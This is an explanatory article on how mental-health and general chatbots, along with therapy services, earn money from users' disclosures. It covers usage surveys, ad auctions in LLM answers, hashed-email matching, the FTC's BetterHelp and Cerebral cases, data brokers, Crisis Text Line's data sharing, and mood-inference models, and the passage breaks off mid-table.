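# Advertising and data monetization in mental-health chatbots

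## Who uses chatbots for emotional support and who pays for them

Mental-health chatbots are conversational AI products that companies offer, or that people reasonably take, as a source of therapy or psychological support. They cost money to run, but many users pay nothing. Operators can make up the difference from the conversations by passing data to an advertising platform (a company such as Meta or Snap that sells advertisers access to selected users), showing ads near the chat, having the chatbot recommend a product for a fee, or selling upgrades to people who have grown attached to it. This is more delicate than ordinary online advertising because users talk about depression, grief and suicidal thoughts, which they have often told nobody else about.

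### The products

Kai is a current mental-health chatbot that works inside a messaging app. Researchers at Reichman University in Israel tested it with distressed students. Many mental-health chatbots are simpler than the name suggests. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 92.5% of them relied entirely on decision trees, where a clinician writes the dialogue in advance and the program picks the next line. Users complain that these scripts are repetitive and cannot handle unexpected answers.

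That frustration is one reason people turn to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for emotional support, although these aren't sold as therapy. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write a new reply to each message. Companion apps, of which Replika is the best known, use the same technology to play a friend or partner over months or years. Online therapy services such as BetterHelp connect users with human counselors but collect similar disclosures through similar apps.

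The line between general-purpose and mental-health chatbots is not sharp. Kwesi and colleagues group Replika with the general-purpose chatbots, while *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) lists it among products marketed explicitly for mental-health support. This matters because a company's description of its product helps determine which rules apply to it.

### How many people use them

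The most quoted recent figure, "nearly a third", comes from *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a survey of 584 adults who already use generative AI. It found that 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. The respondents lived in Israel, and the figure counts anyone who had used AI this way at least once, as Blizovsky (2026) explains on the Israeli science site Hayadan. The study appeared in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, according to Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026).

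Other surveys found higher numbers: one of Americans under 50 by Ueda and colleagues, one for George Mason University (Open Minds, *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*), and one by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos (Euronews, 2026).

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | 584 adult AI users in Israel | Emotional support or coping advice, at least once | 29.3% |
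| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49, October 2025 | Mental-health support, at least one day in a typical week | 35.2% |
| Open Minds | 507 US adults, December 2025 | Help with stress, anxiety or other mental-health needs | 53.6% |
| Euronews | 19,000 adults in 18 countries, January–February 2026 | Seeking mental-health advice through AI | Over 60% |

The Israeli survey found a lower share than the survey that asked everyone, including people who don't use AI, about a typical week. It should have found a higher one, because it left out people who never use AI and counted a single occasion as use. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since "stress" applies to nearly everybody. Recruitment probably explains part of it too, since Ueda and colleagues used a commercial online panel and warn against reading their percentages as national estimates. It seems safe to say that the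 habit is common, but not to give a percentage for the whole population.

Chatbot use is more firmly linked to distress. In the Israeli data, distress predicted use better than any other factor measured, including how anxiously people attach to others. In the United States, Ueda and colleagues found that respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support, after adjustment for income, age and other factors. Those with suicidal thoughts in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users, a group of 99 people who spent hours a week using AI this way. Both surveys measured people only once, so we can't tell from them whether distress leads people to chatbots or heavy use deepens distress. The direction hardly matters to an advertiser, because the people who confide most in a chatbot are disproportionately unwell in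 either case.

More than three-quarters of psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey reported that patients turn to AI for mental-health support (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap as patients increasingly turn to AI*). Li, Huang and colleagues (2025, *LLM Use for Mental Health*) collected 112,698 social media posts that mention both a chatbot and a mental-health condition, and found that the volume grew more than fivefold between early 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT models dominated the discussion. Posts are a poor proxy for use, since talk about chatbots of every kind grew in those years, but they suggest that people disclose mostly to general-purpose products and only rarely to ones that clinicians designed.

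OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% came to over a million people, as TechBriefly calculated in *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. If the 2025 rates still held, about 1.8 million people a week would have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 840,000 would show possible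 signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, and rare events are hard to count. If 1,500 in every million users disclose suicidal plans, and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it will add about 1,000 false cases per million users. The detector will also miss some true cases, which lowers the count. The categories are narrow and leave out somebody who types every night about a divorce or a low mood. The estimates are best read as a rough count of emergencies, far below the number of people who confide in ChatGPT.

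To produce these estimates, OpenAI had to sort live conversations by the user's apparent mental state. It did so for safety, and nothing in the estimates indicates a commercial use. But an operator that can recognize a crisis well enough to offer a helpline could technically use that ability for other purposes.

### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions are the most straightforward source of revenue, but most users do not buy one. Faisal puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at over 100 million, including business accounts, or roughly one in twelve weekly users. Serving the rest still costs money. Subscriptions also give companies a reason to make leaving hard, and in a companion app, users' attachment keeps them paying.

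Employers or insurers may pay on the user's behalf. Some US employers offer chatbots as a mental-health benefit. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Anat Shoshani, the psychologist who led the Kai study, has called for insurers to cover therapy that combines AI with human supervision. Her proposal would spare users both the fee and the ads, but it would also bring their conversations closer to the institutions that many users least want reading them.

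Advertising is the obvious way to earn money from users who pay nothing. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the cost of building and running large language models and points to Google's ad revenue, which exceeded $260 billion in 2024. OpenAI has tested labeled ads below ChatGPT's answers in the United States, on the free tier and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, according to *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users* (The Keyword, 2026).

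Operators can also make money from data in less visible ways. An operator might sell records to a data broker, a company that compiles and resells personal data about people who are not its customers. It might use conversations to improve its models. Or it might send details of its users to an advertising platform to find more customers like them, which US regulators accused BetterHelp of doing. In that case the operator pays the platform and profits later from new subscribers, so it can truthfully say that it does not sell personal data even though it profits from sharing it.

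Four parties have a stake in these arrangements. Users want relief and discretion. Operators want revenue and have a reputation to protect. Advertisers want buyers and as much information about them as possible. Regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, can act only within the powers that legislators have given them. Economic models of advertising can easily leave out the user's welfare. Xu and colleagues, for example, set out to maximize "social welfare", which they define as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform. They treat the user's interests as constraints, under which ads should carry labels, suit the surrounding text and not slow the reply. This is a normal way to design an ad auction, but it doesn't account for whether the user would be better off without the ad.

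### How one ad reaches one person

Maya, a hypothetical person who sleeps badly, visits a sleep app's website and leaves without buying. The site contains a tracking pixel, a piece of code that reports visitors' actions to an advertising platform. Because the platform now has a record of her visit, the app's maker can pay to show her its ad on other sites, a practice called retargeting.

Maya could have seen the same ad without the visit. The app's maker can upload its customers' email addresses to the platform, usually after hashing them, which means turning each address into a fixed string of characters. Two companies that hold the same address get the same string, so the platform can still match the uploaded addresses to its own account holders. The accounts that match form a matched audience, which includes Maya if she once opened a trial account with the app. If she didn't, the platform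 can still place her in a lookalike audience, made up of people whose behavior resembles that of the people on the list. All of this is behavioral targeting, which means choosing who sees an ad based on records of what people did or said earlier.

Maya asks a chatbot why she wakes at four every morning feeling hopeless, and an ad for a sleep app appears under the answer. If the operator chose the ad using only that conversation, this is contextual advertising, which doesn't require a profile of her. People usually consider this method more private than advertising based on a profile. That is reasonable when the context is a web page about mattresses, but here it is something Maya told the chatbot in confidence.

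Xu and colleagues describe how the choice could work. Advertisers bid in advance on broad subjects, which the paper calls genres, and the platform estimates how well each genre fits each possible position in the answer. An ad's estimated value at a position is the advertiser's bid for a genre multiplied by the probability that the genre fits, added up over all genres:

value ≈ Σ (bid for genre × probability that the genre fits)

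Suppose the sleep app bids 2 cents for "wellness", which fits Maya's conversation with probability 0.8, and a furniture shop bids 3 cents for "bedroom", which fits with probability 0.3. Each score is the bid times the probability, so the sleep app wins with 1.6 cents to the shop's 0.9. Under the auction rule that Xu and colleagues adopt, the winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part, here 0.9 cents.

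The genres exist partly to protect privacy. If advertisers bid on each message, they might get to see it, whereas a bid on "wellness" reveals nothing about Maya. But if she clicks, she reaches the advertiser's site through an ad bought for a particular genre, and the narrower the genre, the more her visit reveals about her. Narrower genres also make the auction more accurate, which creates commercial pressure to narrow them.

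### What the law covers and what users think it covers

If Maya had said the same thing to a psychologist, the US medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), would normally have restricted what the psychologist could do with it. HIPAA applies to certain kinds of organization rather than to health information as such. It covers chiefly health-care providers and health plans, along with the contractors that handle patient data for them, known as business associates. Most chatbot companies are neither providers nor contractors of providers, so HIPAA does not protect the same sentence when a person types it into ChatGPT. If a hospital supplies a chatbot to its patients, however, the company behind it may be a business associate.

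Medical-device law leaves a similar gap. Products meant to diagnose or treat disease may need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while "general wellness" products do not. Kwesi and colleagues give the example of Replika, which can claim to calm anxiety without claiming to treat an anxiety disorder. FDA review concerns safety and effectiveness, so it would not bring a chatbot under HIPAA. But the wellness label keeps a product outside both FDA review and HIPAA while it still attracts people who want treatment.

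In August and September 2024, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental-health support at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Seven participants mistakenly believed that HIPAA or similar health rules protected their chats. One had always signed confidentiality papers with therapists and supposed that ChatGPT's terms contained the equivalent: "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit." Kwesi and colleagues interpret this as a confusion of humanlike empathy with humanlike accountability, in which users assume that a chatbot that responds like a therapist also has a therapist's duties.

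Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how companies store or use what they type, and 13 never read privacy policies. Still, 13 worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats, and ten took precautions such as leaving out names. One participant presented her troubles as those of a character in a book, which hides her identity from a human reader but does much less against an operator that knows which account sent the messages.

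Other participants thought they had little to protect. One man worried about hackers getting a credit card, but not about what he had told the chatbot about his weight, a subject he kept from his wife. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for this tendency to undervalue emotional disclosures compared with things like bank details, whose misuse is easier to picture. Cost was also a major factor, as about half of the participants described professional care as unaffordable or out of reach. Several knew the risks but used a chatbot anyway because they needed help that day.

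The interviews covered 21 volunteers from an online panel, so they cannot show how common any of these beliefs are. They also took place more than a year before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. Even so, one participant said that whatever she shared about her mental health was "probably sold by whoever is behind ChatGPT" and then used to target her purchases. She took no precautions because she thought all information was treated this way.

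## How data from therapy services reaches advertisers and data brokers

The FTC's case against BetterHelp is the most detailed public account of a therapy service sending its users' disclosures to advertising platforms. The FTC announced the case in March 2023 and finalized a settlement that July. BetterHelp's counselors are human, but new visitors first type answers into software, much as chatbot users do, and any chatbot company can buy the same kinds of advertising.

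BetterHelp settled without a trial and without admitting or denying the allegations, so this account is the FTC's version of events. It is unusually specific, with dates, head counts and internal code names, and FTC staff questioned a senior BetterHelp employee at a hearing.

### What BetterHelp asked and what it promised

BetterHelp's website steered visitors straight into a questionnaire. According to the FTC's complaint, which Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising* reproduces, it asked many of them whether they were "experiencing overwhelming sadness, grief, or depression" and whether they had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. It also asked about medication, worries about intimacy and earlier therapy. Visitors answered these questions before they created an account with an email address and phone number and entered a credit card.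 BetterHelp used the answers to match users, who paid $60 to $90 a week, with therapists. It also ran sister sites for Christians, LGBTQ people, couples and teenagers. The teenagers answered the questions before a parent had consented.

BetterHelp placed privacy promises beside the questions in its questionnaire. A banner described the answers as "general and anonymous background information". From at least August 2017, BetterHelp told visitors who reached the question about medication that any information they gave in the questionnaire would "stay private between you and your counselor". It changed "any information" to "this information" in December 2020 and to "your health information" a month later, then removed the sentence in October 2021. On its sites for Christians, LGBTQ people and teenagers, BetterHelp also promised to keep email addresses "strictly private" and said they were "never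 shared, sold, or disclosed to anyone".

The privacy policy was harder to find, behind a small, low-contrast link at the bottom of the page. Until September 2019, it did not indicate that BetterHelp used health information for advertising. It first acknowledged in September 2020 that BetterHelp might also disclose the information to others for that purpose. According to the complaint, BetterHelp had been doing so since 2013.

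BetterHelp also displayed a HIPAA seal on every page from 2013 to 2020, next to seals that outside organizations had issued. No government agency or other outsider had checked its compliance with HIPAA, and hundreds of its therapists weren't subject to the law. The seal gave BetterHelp's customers a reason to believe that HIPAA covered them, whereas the chatbot users in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews who believed this had merely assumed it.

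### How a hashed address finds a Facebook account

BetterHelp hashed its users' email addresses before sending them to Facebook. This made the addresses unreadable, but Facebook could still identify anyone whose account used the same address. *Customer Information Parameters*, the current instructions for advertisers from Facebook's parent company, Meta, illustrates why with an invented address.

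The address is John_Smith@gmail.com. An advertiser first removes stray spaces and turns capitals into lowercase, so that everyone starts from the same text. It then runs the address through a standard public formula called SHA-256, which produces 64 characters (shortened here):

john_smith@gmail.com → 62a14e44…9aa0f62f

Suppose John fills in the questionnaire and BetterHelp uploads this string. John gave Facebook his address when he opened his account, so Facebook can run the same formula on it, get the same 64 characters and find them in BetterHelp's upload, without having to work backward from the string to the address. Facebook then knows which of its account holders is on the list. If John had never given Facebook that address, Facebook would have nothing to compare the string with and would learn much less from the upload.

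The complaint alleges that between 2017 and 2018 BetterHelp uploaded lists of over 7 million email addresses, and that Facebook matched over 4 million of them to accounts. Hashing therefore did not protect the matched addresses, though it gave some protection to the remaining 3 million or so. BetterHelp had signed up only a little over 2 million paying users in its history, so unless the lists overlapped heavily, most of the addresses belonged to people who had started signing up and never paid.

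The FTC accepts that hashing offers some protection, since someone who steals a hashed list sees strings instead of addresses. This protection is weaker than it looks, because the thief can hash millions of likely addresses and check for matches. In a 2024 blog post, FTC staff recalled a 2012 warning by the agency's former chief technologist, Ed Felten, that anyone could reverse hashed Social Security numbers in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. The staff added that today's computers can do it in seconds.

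A company tells its users very little when it assures them that it shares "only hashed" email addresses. Meta requires advertisers to hash email addresses and phone numbers, and it uses the hashes to match the advertisers' customers with its own users. Some other identifiers are sent unhashed, including a visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), which Meta tells advertisers never to hash.

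### From a match to an ad

BetterHelp disclosed more than addresses. The tracking pixels on its sites also sent Facebook records known as events, along with an identifier that led to the right account. An event could record that someone had opened an account, entered a credit card or answered a question in a certain way. The complaint's main examples, from both the uploads and the pixels, are these:

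| Recipient and period | What BetterHelp disclosed | People | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2017 | Email addresses of all current and former paying users | Nearly 2 million | Ads asking them to refer their Facebook friends |
| Facebook, January 2018 | That they had opened an account but not paid | Over 70,000 | Retargeting |
| Facebook, November 2018 – March 2020 | That they had been in therapy before | Over 1.5 million | Retargeting and improving ad delivery |
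| Facebook, October 2018 – November 2020 | That they called their finances "good" or "fair" | Over 3.5 million | Finding similar people and improving ad delivery |
| Snapchat, January 2019 | Email and IP addresses | About 5.6 million | Retargeting |
| Criteo, an advertising company, July 2018 – January 2019 | Email addresses, some from the Christian and LGBTQ sites | Over 70,000 | Retargeting |

BetterHelp also used its lists for lookalike advertising, which targets people who resemble existing customers. In 2018, for example, it uploaded the email addresses of over 15,000 paying users to Facebook to find potential new ones. Facebook then showed BetterHelp's ads to people it judged similar to these therapy users, including people who may never have disclosed anything to BetterHelp.

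Each sign-up event also gave Facebook another example of the kind of person who signs up, which it could use to target later ads. The two questionnaire answers that BetterHelp shared most often, about previous therapy and finances, suit this purpose well. People who have been in therapy before may be open to it again, and people with good or fair finances can pay for it.

BetterHelp gave these answers misleading labels. It recorded a "yes" to the question about earlier therapy as "AddToWishlist", one of the ready-made event names Facebook offers advertisers that fit an online shop. In July 2018, according to the complaint, a BetterHelp marketing analyst told a Facebook employee what the label meant. That made the coded data an explicit disclosure about millions of people. The label had hidden little even before then, because a system that looks for people who resemble those with an "AddToWishlist"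 event will find people who resemble therapy patients, whether or not anyone at Facebook knows what the event stands for.

BetterHelp put an analyst who was a recent college graduate with no marketing experience in charge of most decisions about Facebook advertising. Neither the analyst nor the head of marketing regularly reviewed the privacy policy. This seems more like a growth team using ordinary tools on data that needed more care than a scheme to exploit people who were unwell, though the result was the same for the people on the lists.

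The arrangement was profitable for BetterHelp, which gave the company a reason to continue it. BetterHelp spent between $10 million and $20 million on Facebook ads in 2020, and by 2021 the ads were bringing in about 30,000 to 40,000 new users a quarter. If spending had stayed at the 2020 level, each new user would have cost about $60 to $170, or one to three weeks' fees. Spending probably grew with the business, so the actual cost was likely higher.

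### Why being on the list reveals therapy

BetterHelp collected email addresses only from people who were signing up for therapy, so an address on its list revealed that its owner had sought therapy. The FTC therefore treated every upload as a disclosure of health information, even when it contained only addresses. In *FTC to Advertisers*, the law firm Kelley Drye reads this as an implicit rejection of the argument that such identifiers are not personal information.

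The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A list of people who use a chatbot for grief or panic attacks reveals their problem as well as their identity, whereas a list of ChatGPT users reveals almost nothing because people use it for every kind of task. The more narrowly a company designs a product for one condition, the more its customer list reveals, even if the company never shares what users type.

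An email address from BetterHelp's site for LGBTQ people revealed both that someone was LGBTQ and that they were seeking therapy. According to the complaint, BetterHelp also used information about some 600,000 of the site's visitors and users to aim Facebook ads at similar people. Those 600,000 had answered that their LGBTQ identity contributed to their mental-health concerns.

The FTC documented BetterHelp disclosing that millions of people had sought therapy, along with a few facts about them. The case is more limited as evidence about the sharing of intimate details that users confide. In the notice it had to send its users, BetterHelp said it had not shared messages, session transcripts or journal entries, and the only questionnaire answers the notice lists concern earlier therapy and finances. The complaint gives no example of an answer about suicidal thoughts reaching Facebook.

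The FTC argued that disclosure was likely to cause stigma and distress, and that it might affect a person's chances of getting a job, housing or insurance, but it named nobody who had lost any of these and did not measure the harm. It did find that customers were angry after reporters exposed the practice in February 2020. One complained about "ads targeting my mental health 'weakness.'" BetterHelp gave its customer-service staff scripted replies denying that it shared such data.

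BetterHelp had little control over the data after sharing it. It had accepted the platforms' standard terms, which allowed Facebook and Pinterest to use the data for their own research and product development. According to the complaint, Facebook used it to improve its advertising products, among other things. BetterHelp later deleted some of the information from the platforms' advertising tools, but copies remained in their underlying databases.

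### The 2023 order and BetterHelp's reply

BetterHelp denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Vumetric's *FTC* (2023), the company called its conduct "industry-standard practice" and said that some of the largest health providers, health systems and healthcare brands routinely did the same.

BetterHelp was probably right that its practices were common in the industry. A federal judge in California has since certified four classes of Facebook users who allege that Meta's tracking tools collected their health information on healthcare providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. But common practice is a weak defense here, because most of the charges concerned the gap between what BetterHelp promised and what it did, which competitors' broken promises don't excuse.

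The FTC concluded that the benefits to consumers of BetterHelp's data sharing did not outweigh the harm. BetterHelp could have made a better case by arguing that a reminder ad may bring someone back to treatment they need. But it already reached people through ads on television, radio, podcasts and search engines, none of which required it to give Facebook a list of patients.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists eight counts against BetterHelp. The second is that the company acted unfairly by failing to get people's express consent before it collected, used and disclosed their health information. Under that theory, a chatbot company that made no privacy promises could still break the law by sending its customer list to an advertising platform without consent. BetterHelp settled, so no judge tested the theory in this case.

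The FTC's *Decision and Order* of July 7, 2023 sets out the settlement, which required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million and bars it from disclosing health information to outside companies for advertising. Health information includes anything a company infers from health data and even the fact that someone has an account, so BetterHelp can't use its customer list to build a lookalike audience. It also may not share a person's other details in order to target that person with ads.

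BetterHelp needs consent for disclosures that remain legal, and a line in a privacy policy isn't enough. It must tell people separately and prominently what it will share, with whom and why, and they must then clearly agree. An outside assessor has to check its privacy program every two years for 20 years. When the FTC announced the case, it noted that each violation of the order could cost the company up to $50,120.

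The order's deletion provision is the least certain to work. If a company had received data without proper consent, BetterHelp had to tell it to delete the data and demand written confirmation. BetterHelp could not advertise through that company again until it had acknowledged the instruction. But the order binds only BetterHelp, which could ask Facebook or Snapchat to delete the data but could not force them to. Deleting a list also doesn't undo what an advertising system has already learned from it.

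BetterHelp took in over $720 million in 2021, so the $7.8 million payment was about four days' revenue. It was also less than the company had spent on Facebook ads in 2020. The restrictions on advertising probably matter more to BetterHelp than the money.

### Refunds and lawsuits since 2023

The $7.8 million settlement went to people who had paid for BetterHelp between August 2017 and December 2020. In May 2024, about 800,000 of them began receiving notices that they were eligible for just under $10 each, according to ABC News' *BetterHelp customers begin receiving refund notices from $7.8M data privacy settlement*. The first payments totaled nearly $5.2 million. The FTC reports that because some people never accepted their payments, the administrator began a second round of more than $2.6 million for over 534,000 people who had accepted theirs. That adds about $5 each. Visitors whose addresses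 went to Facebook but who never paid for BetterHelp got nothing, although they probably made up most of the people on the lists Facebook received.

Customers have also sued BetterHelp in a federal court in California. In October 2024 a judge narrowed the proposed class action but let it go ahead, according to Law360's *In re*. BetterHelp then tried to make the plaintiffs use their real names in public, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in August 2025. He reasoned that naming them would arguably intrude on their privacy more than the disclosures they were suing over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Betterhelp Bid to Reveal Plaintiffs' Names in Privacy Suit Fails* (2025). In February 2026 the plaintiffs filed a narrower complaint that limited some claims to Californians, according to MLex's *Privacy plaintiffs narrow claims in BetterHelp data-sharing class action* (2026). No court appears to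 have decided yet whether BetterHelp owes them anything.

A court ruled in October 2025 that BetterHelp's insurer had to pay for the company's defense in the class action, and the two sides settled their coverage dispute the following February, according to Bloomberg Law's *BetterHelp, Loews Insurer Settle Coverage Case Over Privacy Suit* (2026). When insurance covers such suits, they deter companies less, at least until premiums rise.

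The BetterHelp order doesn't seem to have ended the practice elsewhere. In July 2026 the FTC, with Utah and Los Angeles County, sued Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that sells prescription treatments by subscription, including for anxiety and depression. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the FTC alleges that the company shared customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others while telling customers that its process was "100% online, private, and secure". Like BetterHelp, it allegedly used both customer lists and trackers that report events. The court has not ruled on these claims, and much of the suit concerns billing.

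### Cerebral and the tracking pixel

The FTC's 2024 case against Cerebral, an online provider of therapy and psychiatric medication, was mainly about trackers. Once installed, a tracking pixel sends data on what every visitor does without anyone at the company reviewing it, whereas uploading a customer list requires an employee to choose the names and send the file each time. The FTC alleged that trackers on Cerebral's website and apps had passed on information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The information included names, medical and prescription histories, and insurance details, a good deal more than the two questionnaire answers in BetterHelp's notice to its users.

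Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to stop using health information for most advertising. Most of the money was for continuing to charge customers who had asked to cancel their subscriptions. The FTC has sent refunds to those customers, not to people whose data Cerebral had shared. Some of the people whose data was shared, Californians who had received a notice from Cerebral about its trackers, could claim cash and credits from a separate $500,000 private settlement, according to *$500K Cerebral Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*.

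In a similar suit, patients of Thriveworks, another online mental-health provider, alleged that the company had shared sensitive information with Google and LinkedIn without their express consent. Thriveworks agreed to pay $1.9 million, according to *$1.9M Thriveworks Settlement Wraps Up Class Action Lawsuit Over Alleged Data Disclosure*, and the settlement covers people whose private communications in its patient portal may have been exposed. A settlement doesn't establish that the allegation was true, but a tracker on a page where people write to their therapist may collect more than the fact that they visited.

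### What data brokers offer

Companies can also make money from health data without advertising. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), Duke University researcher Joanne Kim spent two months contacting 37 data brokers to test how easily a stranger could buy mental-health data in bulk. Twenty-six replied, and 11 were willing and able to sell. They offered information about people with depression, anxiety, insomnia or attention disorders, sometimes with details such as age, ethnicity, religion, credit score and whether there were children in the home.

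One broker quoted $275 for 5,000 aggregated records, or about 5.5 cents each. Others wanted $75,000 or $100,000 a year for access. Kim often couldn't tell whether the data would identify people, but some brokers explicitly offered names and addresses. The ten brokers who engaged most with Kim asked what she wanted the data for, but she saw no sign that they checked her answer.

Kim's study, based on emails, phone calls and price quotes, shows that such lists were for sale, but not that their labels were accurate. A broker may list somebody as depressed based on a purchase or a survey answer, without any medical record. Kim also did not trace records to a particular therapy service or chatbot, so her study does not prove that chatbot companies sell conversations. It does show that a company with such records to sell would have had a market. Utah has since banned mental-health chatbots from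 selling users' identifiable health information.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The conversations themselves also have commercial value, even without names attached. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in crisis, many of them suicidal. In 2018 it launched a for-profit company, Loris, which sells software that helps customer-service agents handle difficult conversations. Crisis Text Line gave Loris data from its conversations because exchanges in which volunteers calm desperate people are useful for developing such software. Alexandra Levine's January 2022 Politico article, *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions*, brought the arrangement to wide attention.

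Crisis Text Line argued that the arrangement was safe and served its mission. It removed names and other identifying details before sharing data, disclosed the sharing in its terms of service, and denied commercializing sensitive conversations. It also owned part of Loris and expected a share of the revenue, which would help pay for its free service. The funding argument deserves serious consideration, because a free crisis line needs money from somewhere, and selling software to call centers is less intrusive than showing ads to people who are thinking about suicide.

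The consent is harder to defend, because people who text a crisis line in acute distress are unlikely to open a link to the terms of service, let alone consider the terms carefully. Removing names also leaves some risk, since an account of a specific death in a small town may identify its author. No one has shown that Loris or anyone else identified a texter this way.

Within days of the Politico article, Crisis Text Line ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete what it had received. The organization said that Loris had not accessed the data since early 2020. danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member who had supported the arrangement, wrote that they had been wrong to share the data.

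BetterHelp shared users' identities in hashed form but not their conversations, while Crisis Text Line shared conversations after removing identities. Each could truthfully claim to have protected something, but people objected in both cases, which suggests that they care about more than whether a stranger can link their words to their name. Many did not expect a request for help to be used commercially. Chatbot companies that train new models on users' conversations face the same objection, since a company can remove names and still profit from what people confided.

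### Cases against AI chatbots

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have brought a public case alleging that a mental-health chatbot passed users' disclosures to advertisers or data brokers. Private plaintiffs have made similar allegations about two general-purpose products, but no court has found any of those allegations proven.

One of the suits, *Couture v. OpenAI*, was filed in a federal court in California on May 13, 2026. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user, alleges that OpenAI put Meta's tracking pixel and Google's analytics code on ChatGPT's website. According to PPC Land, she claims that these sent users' conversation topics, email addresses and other identifiers to Meta and Google in real time, without users' knowledge or consent. Couture had used ChatGPT to research health, finances and other matters, and she is suing on behalf of everyone in the United States who entered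 queries on the site. Futurism's *Privacy Who?* reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

A tracker could reveal the topic of a conversation without sending the conversation itself. Tracking code commonly reports the title of the page a visitor is on, and ChatGPT gives each conversation a short descriptive title. If a tracker picked up a title such as "Coping after a miscarriage" together with an email address, the recipient would learn more than Facebook learned from BetterHelp's lists. The court would have to establish whether anything like this happened.

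The other suit, filed in March 2026, was against Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions in conversation. It alleged that trackers gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). The plaintiff had asked Perplexity for legal and financial advice. Futurism reports that the plaintiff's side voluntarily dropped the case, so the suit did not establish what Perplexity did.

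The lack of a regulator's case is only modestly reassuring. Users can't see what a website's trackers send, and BetterHelp's customers had no practical way to discover that it was sharing their data. The FTC says the sharing began in 2013. Reporters exposed it in 2020, and the FTC didn't bring charges until 2023. That was ten years after the sharing began, and most of today's AI chatbots haven't existed that long.

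## How advertising systems infer emotional states

BetterHelp gave Facebook information that people had typed into a questionnaire. Advertising systems can also estimate how people feel from what they search for, post or type to a chatbot, even if they never mention their mood. Emotional-state targeting uses such estimates to decide who sees which ad, or when.

### From signals to a mood score

The technique predates today's chatbots and can infer more than moods. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) describes how the US retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had told it they were pregnant, and used the pattern to build a "pregnancy prediction" score. When other customers began to buy similar things, Target assumed they were pregnant too and sent them marketing such as booklets about diapers.

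Companies produce a mood score in the same way. A company collects signals, such as searches, posts, phone-sensor readings or chat messages. It also needs labels, which are records of how some people felt at the time, and it usually gets them by asking. A program called a classifier learns which signals tend to go with which label, and can then score people who never answered a question about their mood. It might give a 70% probability that Maya, the poor sleeper from the earlier example, felt low between nine and midnight on Tuesday. The ad system can treat that score like any other fact about her. For instance, it can show a certain ad only to people above a threshold, or let advertisers bid more to reach them.

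The main difficulty in training a model to infer emotional states is getting labels, meaning records of how people felt or whether they had a diagnosis. Companies can log searches automatically, but people soon tire of questions about their feelings, and a company rarely knows who has a diagnosis. Researchers often use online behavior typical of a condition as a stand-in for a diagnosis. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, cite evidence that models trained this way perform poorly on new data. They add that passing states, such as an evening of anxiety, have proved harder to detect than lasting traits.

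### Yahoo! JAPAN's two mood models

Yahoo! JAPAN, a web portal with about 80 million registered users, carried out nearly the whole sequence in a study with Keio University, *NationalMood* (Okoshi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020). The methods now look simple, but the paper gives more detail about how the work was done than advertising companies usually publish.

Researchers followed 460 iPhone users for 90 days, from November 2019 to January 2020. An app recorded movement, air pressure, battery level, location, network connections, local weather and screen use. Up to six times a day, it also prompted participants to rate how they felt on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. Participants earned points toward a payment by answering.

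The researchers trained a model on the sensor data to classify mood in three-hour windows as negative, neutral or positive. It was right 66.6% of the time overall. The table gives its results for each mood. Precision is the share of the model's predictions for that mood that were right, and recall is the share of actual cases it identified. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Mood | Precision | Recall | Implied share of windows |
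|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.23 | 0.36 | About 8% |
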